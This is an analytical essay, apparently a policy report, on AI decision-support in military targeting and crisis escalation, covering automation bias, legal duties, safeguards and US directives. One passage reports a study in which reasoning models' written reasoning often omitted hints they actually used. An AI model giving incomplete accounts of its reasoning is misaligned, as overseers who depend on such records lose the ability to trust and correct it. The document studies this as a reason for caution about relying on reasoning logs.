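Southern analysts think the north is three times as likely to mobilise if it is planning an attack as if it isn't. When the north mobilises, they therefore triple their odds of an attack from 1:4 (20 per cent) to 3:4 (43 per cent), so the south mobilises as well. If northern analysts apply the same multiplier to the south's mobilisation, their estimate that the south is planning an attack rises from 35 to 62 per cent.

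The southern mobilisation now appears to be independent confirmation of the original mistake, but it was a response to the northern mobilisation. The northern analysts should ask how likely the south would be to mobilise out of fear alone. If it would be just as likely, the multiplier is 1 and their estimate should stay at 35. Finding the software's error at this stage would lower the northern estimate, but both armies would already be in the field.

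CISS argues that a state planning a first strike may be able to estimate the damage precisely but cannot predict the enemy's response with the same confidence. It worries that rankings and probabilities will make war look more manageable than it is, and so weaken the fear that deters leaders from starting a war. This argument depends on leaders' psychology, which CISS does not measure.

One experiment tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 640 scenarios about military intervention, 100 times each. The estimated chance of victory and the level of domestic support influenced the models' recommendations roughly twice as much as considerations such as civilian deaths and economic costs. If a system weighs these factors in the same way, exaggerating the chance of victory in an assessment could push it further towards recommending war than a similar error about casualties.

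The best-known near miss happened in 1983, without AI. A Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an officer who trusted the system more might not have assumed it was wrong. An AI version would have a further weakness because developers would have to train it on simulated attacks.

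### What the law requires a commander to know

The law of war also makes a commander's duties depend on the assessment. According to the Lieber Institute, attackers must:

- make efforts to verify that the target is a military one
- presume that a person or object is civilian in cases of doubt
- take constant care to spare civilians
- refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

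The summary of the observation post's report, which mentioned the fuel drums but left out the passengers, can make an unlawful attack look lawful. A commander who reads only the summary may feel no doubt, and so see no reason to presume that the vehicles are civilian. The omission also affects both sides of the proportionality judgement, the last duty on the list. The expected civilian harm looks smaller because the summary mentions no civilians, and the expected advantage looks larger because the vehicles seem to be carrying fuel for an army.

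Proportionality has no formula, and the usual test is what a reasonable commander would judge in good faith. Whether a commander who attacks on the basis of a false assessment has broken the law depends largely on whether it was feasible to check, so the time for review matters legally as well as practically. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The Lieber Institute's article objects that states increasingly skip slower steps that might have avoided civilian harm and go straight to asking how much is acceptable. It adds that commanders remain responsible when they rely on AI.

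Rules written specifically for military AI often miss this problem. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) says that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action. *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026) similarly criticises AI companies for concentrating their prohibitions on extreme cases, such as weapons that act without human involvement. Both gaps are in policy, and the law of war still applies to a strike that a person orders after reading an AI summary.

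### Is a human decision enough?

Militaries usually answer such worries by saying that a human still decides. Shany and Shereshevsky take this answer seriously. Soldiers have always made choices under pressure from comrades and superiors, and courts still hold them responsible, so pressure to agree with software doesn't remove choice either. They also point out that people don't always agree with the software, citing the experiments that found military personnel sceptical of AI and a study by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg. In that study, national-security experts were less likely to start military action when AI, rather than humans, had done the intelligence analysis.

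The weakness of this reply is that a person can decide only about the situation as they understand it. Shany and Shereshevsky give the example of a commander whose system reports a weapons cache in a residential building and rates it as certain that no civilians are there. The commander can refuse to strike out of compassion, or because the target isn't worth a bomb. But if a family is on the second floor, the commander doesn't know there is anyone to have compassion for. Human approval therefore protects better against a bad recommendation than against a false description.

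People's caution about AI may also depend on its role. Shany and Shereshevsky mention another study by Christopher Whyte in which people were readier to rely on AI when it assisted human intelligence gathering than when its output was the only basis for a decision. AI usually assists with assessments rather than producing them alone, so people who are cautious about purely machine-made intelligence may not be as cautious about an analyst's report that AI helped to write.

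### Compared with what?

Human assessments fail too. People had years to correct the record for the school in Minab, and Shany and Shereshevsky point out that commanders may also rely too much on intelligence officers. If officers are wrong about 10 per cent of targets and software about 5 per cent, a force that refused to switch to software would be accepting 100 wrong targets on a list of 1,000 instead of 50.

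If software halves a force's targeting error rate from 10% to 5% but also lets it go from 100 targets a year to 18,250, the number of wrong targets rises from 10 a year to about 910. The right comparison depends on what the force would have done without the software. A navy defending against a fixed number of incoming missiles gains from any improvement in accuracy, but an air force that can always add another building to its target list may not reduce its total errors.

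More accurate AI could also prevent a crisis. If the northern country's software had correctly identified the southern exercise, the estimate would have stayed at 20 per cent and neither army would have moved. Horowitz thinks AI could make nuclear systems safer in some uses and more dangerous in others, and says there isn't yet enough evidence to measure the overall effect. He expects the balance to change with time, because people tend to overestimate a new technology and stop looking for errors, but may later underestimate it. He also argues that a state confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to take risks with AI, because it doesn't need to act within minutes.

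Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) questions the assumption that AI will speed up combat and make accidental escalation more likely. It distinguishes prediction, or filling in missing information, from judgement, or deciding what outcomes are worth. Machine learning makes prediction easier, but people still have to supply the judgement, so the paper argues that humans will matter even more in war. It also warns that wars fought with AI could drag on with ambiguous results. The pace of the strikes on Iran counts against the paper's doubts about speed, at least for targeting. The distinction between prediction and judgement is still useful in the case of the two neighbours. Software could put the chance of an attack at exactly 20 per cent, and a government that feared being caught unprepared could decide that this was enough to mobilise.

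## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Each of the four effects needs its own remedy. An analyst can use a link to the observation post's report to correct a misreading of the convoy, but the link won't add a roadblock to the list of options. Similarly, a well-tested score won't draw attention to a risk the system never measured. Most experiments on these remedies used civilians and civilian tasks. Two remedies that sound like common sense, explaining the AI's answer and adding a second person, did poorly in these experiments.

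### Links back to the original report

To protect interpretation, software can link every claim to its source passage. An analyst who clicked on "fuel drums" in the first convoy summary would open the observation post's report and see, next to the drums, the mention of possible children and the warning that these might not be the same trucks.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied less on the model's wrong answers when it gave sources. When it gave an explanation, they relied more on both its right and wrong answers.

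Each link has to lead to a source that supports the sentence beside it, and that source has to be the original report, not an AI summary of it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) checked four AI search tools and found that 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence beside them, but only 51.5 per cent of sentences were fully supported. Those tools are three years old, but a headquarters could measure the same two rates in its own system by checking a few hundred sentences.

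If a paragraph makes ten claims and each takes two minutes to trace, checking it takes 20 minutes. In Iran, 20 reviewers working around the clock would have had enough time, with 29 minutes per target, but they would have had only 14 minutes if they worked in shifts. Under pressure, analysts will probably trace only the claims that look odd, and few claims in a fluent summary do. When time is short, it is better to trace the one or two claims on which the decision depends, such as the claim about nuclear components in the case of the Chinese ship.

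Tracing claims doesn't reveal an omission unless the analyst reads past the linked passage.

### Staff options before the machine's

Staff can write their own plans before they see the AI's first one, so that it doesn't narrow the options they consider. In *Timing Matters* (2025), Qin and colleagues had 60 people come up with ideas for a piece of writing. Those who used a language model from the start produced fewer original ideas than those who thought alone first.

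The evidence on single judgements is more mixed. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of slowing people down, including making them decide before they saw the AI's advice. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a staff might well ask to have such a feature switched off.

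In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, including when it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first can therefore lead people to anchor on their own judgment instead of the AI's. When developing courses of action, a staff can reduce this risk by listing options without picking a favourite.

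Recording an answer first did not slow the radiologists overall, but writing plans takes longer. In DASH-2, human staff needed about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action. At that rate, twenty problems in an hour would require 320 minutes of work, or six teams working in parallel. The software can run in the meantime with its screen hidden, so the commander waits at most 16 minutes. A tired team could still defeat the purpose by writing three versions of the same strike.

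### Stated thresholds and missing risks

A display can state what its alert threshold means. For the launcher detector at its loose setting, it might read: "Of every 100 flags, about 15 are real. Of every 100 launchers, we miss about 10." Counts like these are easier to reason with than percentages. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017), which combined 35 articles, found that about 24 per cent of people solved such problems when given counts, compared with 4 per cent when given probabilities. Because about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong with counts, the display should do the arithmetic. That requires an estimate of how many launchers there are, which in war may be little better than a guess.

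The display can also list what the system doesn't measure. A list for the convoy might include passengers under the covers, small children and the neighbouring government's reaction. An officer who read it would still have to find out how many children were there. The closest experiment, *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023), prompted people to think about relevant facts that a model couldn't observe. The prompts changed how people combined those facts with the model's prediction, but didn't reliably improve their own predictions.

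Such a list takes seconds to read, but people under pressure can tick it off without thinking. Surgical checklists have had mixed results. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after a safety checklist was introduced. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, the rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be chance. A list might work better if it required an action, such as one more drone pass whenever nobody has counted the passengers.

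### Calibrated scores and AI labels

Engineers can often correct an overconfident classifier without retraining it. The simplest method, temperature scaling, raises the odds behind every score to the same power:

corrected odds = stated odds^(1/T)

They choose T using old cases where the truth is known. The invented truck classifier was right only 76 per cent of the time when its confidence was 95 per cent. With T = 2.5, a confidence of 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes 19^(1/2.5) ≈ 3.2 to 1, which is 76 per cent. A confidence of 80 per cent becomes 64 per cent, which also matches the classifier's accuracy at that level.

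Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used this method to cut one image classifier's average calibration error from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. The arithmetic is nearly free, but the old cases aren't. To measure the accuracy of one band of scores to within 5 points, when the true figure is about 80 per cent, testers need roughly

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 250 cases

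In wartime, a force may never learn the truth about most of its cases. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that the correction also becomes less reliable as new data move away from the training data. Trucks painted with stripes or a change of season could be enough to cause this, and the displayed score would look as exact as before.

Labels on AI-written passages address a different problem, which is that readers may believe a person has checked the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by about 10 percentage points, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated,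 Even if True or Human-Made* that labels did lower belief in news headlines, both true and false.

A label can therefore have no effect or reduce trust in good and bad work alike. It is more useful when it shows the next person in the chain what to check. A senior analyst who reads "AI wrote this sentence and nobody has opened the source" knows to open the source, but can't work out what to do from "produced with AI assistance". With millions of people using GenAI.mil, the vaguer label could soon appear on almost every document.

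### Explanations, training and a second person

An AI that explains its answers isn't necessarily easier to correct, though many people hope it will be. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI about as accurate as they were, for tasks such as judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct, and didn't improve the combined accuracy of person and AI.

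*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) suggests why explanations sometimes work. In experiments with 731 people, many of them solving mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. By that standard, a box drawn around a rifle is a good explanation, but a paragraph arguing that a convoy is probably military is a poor one, because checking it takes as long as doing the analysis.

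Training reduces some errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Teams of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), some of the 24 participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training. They later checked the aid more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. A force could copy this cheaply by planting known errors in exercises.

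Warnings may achieve less without training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were misusing its driver-assistance system. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts. Drivers received no training and could ignore the accompanying notes, and four months later the US road-safety regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked. The paper also contrasts the Army's Patriot missile system, whose procedures biased crews towards trusting the machine, with the Navy's Aegis, whose procedures biased them towards their own judgement. Neither bias is safe, since Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, killing three people, and an Aegis crew shot down the Iranian airliner.

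### Comparing competing hypotheses

Intelligence services had techniques against premature conclusions long before AI. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list every plausible explanation, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the convoy, part of the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Supply column | Refugees |
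| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered loads | Consistent | Consistent |
| Two men with rifles | Consistent | Consistent |
| Passengers, possibly children | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Driver's story of shelling | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The first two rows fit both explanations, so they shouldn't change anyone's view of which is correct. An analyst working from the summary that leaves out the passengers would have only those two rows, but the table would look just as rigorous.

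The technique has done badly in tests. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in it with colleagues from the same cohort who used no set method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in its final probabilities. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that analysts didn't follow all the steps, even without wartime pressure.

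Simple arithmetic did much better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these steps reduced the error by 61 per cent. In the simplest version of the adjustment, if an analyst gives 70 per cent to supplies, 50 to refugees and 20 to anything else, the total is 140 per cent, so dividing each number by 1.4 gives 50, 36 and 14. The calculation takes seconds, but it requires several analysts to have made their estimates separately and not from the same AI paragraph.

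### Why Directive 3000.09 stops at the weapon

A headquarters can adopt most of these measures by itself, but under time pressure it will probably drop any that nobody requires. The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that they can readily understand. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", such as software that recommends a target to an officer, although other testing and legal rules may apply to that software.

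NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a defence official as saying that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. The directive's text is looser, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and permitting some supervised weapons to select and engage targets themselves, for instance to defend a ship against a salvo of missiles.

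Rosen and Anderson-Samways, whose memo the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published, make four recommendations for decision-support systems:

1. Extend the directive to cover them. A named person would be accountable for each engagement, operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage, the system would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review it as a "means or method of warfare".
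2. Fund research on testing, on resistance to tampering and on detecting models that depart from their operators' intent, including trials on simulated ranges under time pressure.
3. Set purchasing standards for reliability and monitoring, and make suppliers declare what they can't explain.
4. Train operators, commanders and technical staff in how these systems fail.

Naming an accountable person has some experimental support. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Reviewing every target at every stage is feasible. With 1,000 targets a day, six stages and five minutes per review, it would take 500 hours a day, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. But these reviews may add little if every reviewer reads the same AI output.

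Records of a model's reasoning are useful for investigations but may not show how it reached an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, but a force shouldn't assume that newer ones are better without testing them.

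CSET also proposes measures that a commander could order without a new directive. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam, units would renew their certification regularly, and an officer in each unit would record the system's flaws and users' mistakes.

### What the rules require now

The main American testing requirement is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). It gives a Pentagon team until 1 June 2027 to write a standard framework covering performance, documentation, testing, security and ethics. The Pentagon must then assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028, which is 22 months after the strike on Minab.

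Unlike the directive, this law covers decision-support systems. It defines a major system as one that has at least 500 users a year, supports operations, planning or other departmental work, and is tied to an important information system. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies, but a targeting tool used by one 20-person cell doesn't. The law calls for assessing models but doesn't explicitly require testing how staff perform with them, so a model could pass even if its users do worse than they did without it.

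For intelligence agencies, Lawfare reports that the same act requires tracking of how well AI systems work and testing standards based on risk.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered faster adoption of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered common testing methods and an AI curriculum within 120 days. It also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially change a model without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help analysts who need to know whether an update has changed a model's answers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted that the deadline for updating the directive fell in early September. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it.

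The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. It had also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight. The warning rule might not have applied to the report on the Chinese ship, since an analyst could say the report rested on a manifest and intercepts as well as a chatbot.

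Congress may close the gap in the directive. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* included a proposal to extend Pentagon policy, within a year, to AI that supports or materially influences decisions to use force, including software for planning and choosing targets. The neighbouring section is meant to put new models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to collect 250 cases with known answers. The Senate bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what appropriate human judgement means. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National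 Defense Authorization*.

Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, is broader and applies to AI across defence. It requires risk assessments and named senior officers responsible for AI. NATO's 2021 principles call for traceability, reliability and human responsibility, but members decide how to meet them. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy is the closest thing to an international standard. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It covers military AI generally, and its measures include testing systems within well-defined uses and training personnel well enough to reduce automation bias. It isn't legally binding and doesn't define how much testing or training is enough, so a state could comply by doing very little.

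### The case against more checks

Checking targets before a strike can also lead to deaths, because enemy launchers may fire during the delay. Suppose a force detects 100 possible missile launchers, of which 95 are real, and a ten-minute check would catch all five mistakes. If each wrong strike would kill three civilians, the check saves 15 lives. But if ten of the real launchers each fire one missile during those ten minutes, and each missile kills two people, the delay leads to 20 deaths.

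Human involvement can cause accidents. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) notes that F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. Kahn argues that requiring human control everywhere can overload people under stress, and prefers testing, training and well-designed procedures. The F/A-18 example applies best to tasks like intercepting missiles, where engineers can test the computer thousands of times against a known right answer, which they can't do for judgments such as who is in a convoy.

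Restrictions can also stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the US Air Force's chief information officer, supports oversight of AI planning tools. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, he said the challenge would be loosening restrictions in time as the software improves. A review date on each restriction would help, as would measuring how many errors each check catches.

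Guthrie, however, writing for the Australian Army, warns that officers who only approve AI outputs will become "validators rather than thinkers", and that a force competing only on speed gives up the advantage of careful reasoning. He offers no data, and speed matters when a launcher is about to fire.

The harm from a delay depends mostly on the target. A force could let crews act within seconds against incoming missiles and allow a few minutes for a moving launcher. It could require a fresh photograph and a traced source for any building that will still be there tomorrow, such as the school in Minab, which had stood in the same place for at least a decade.
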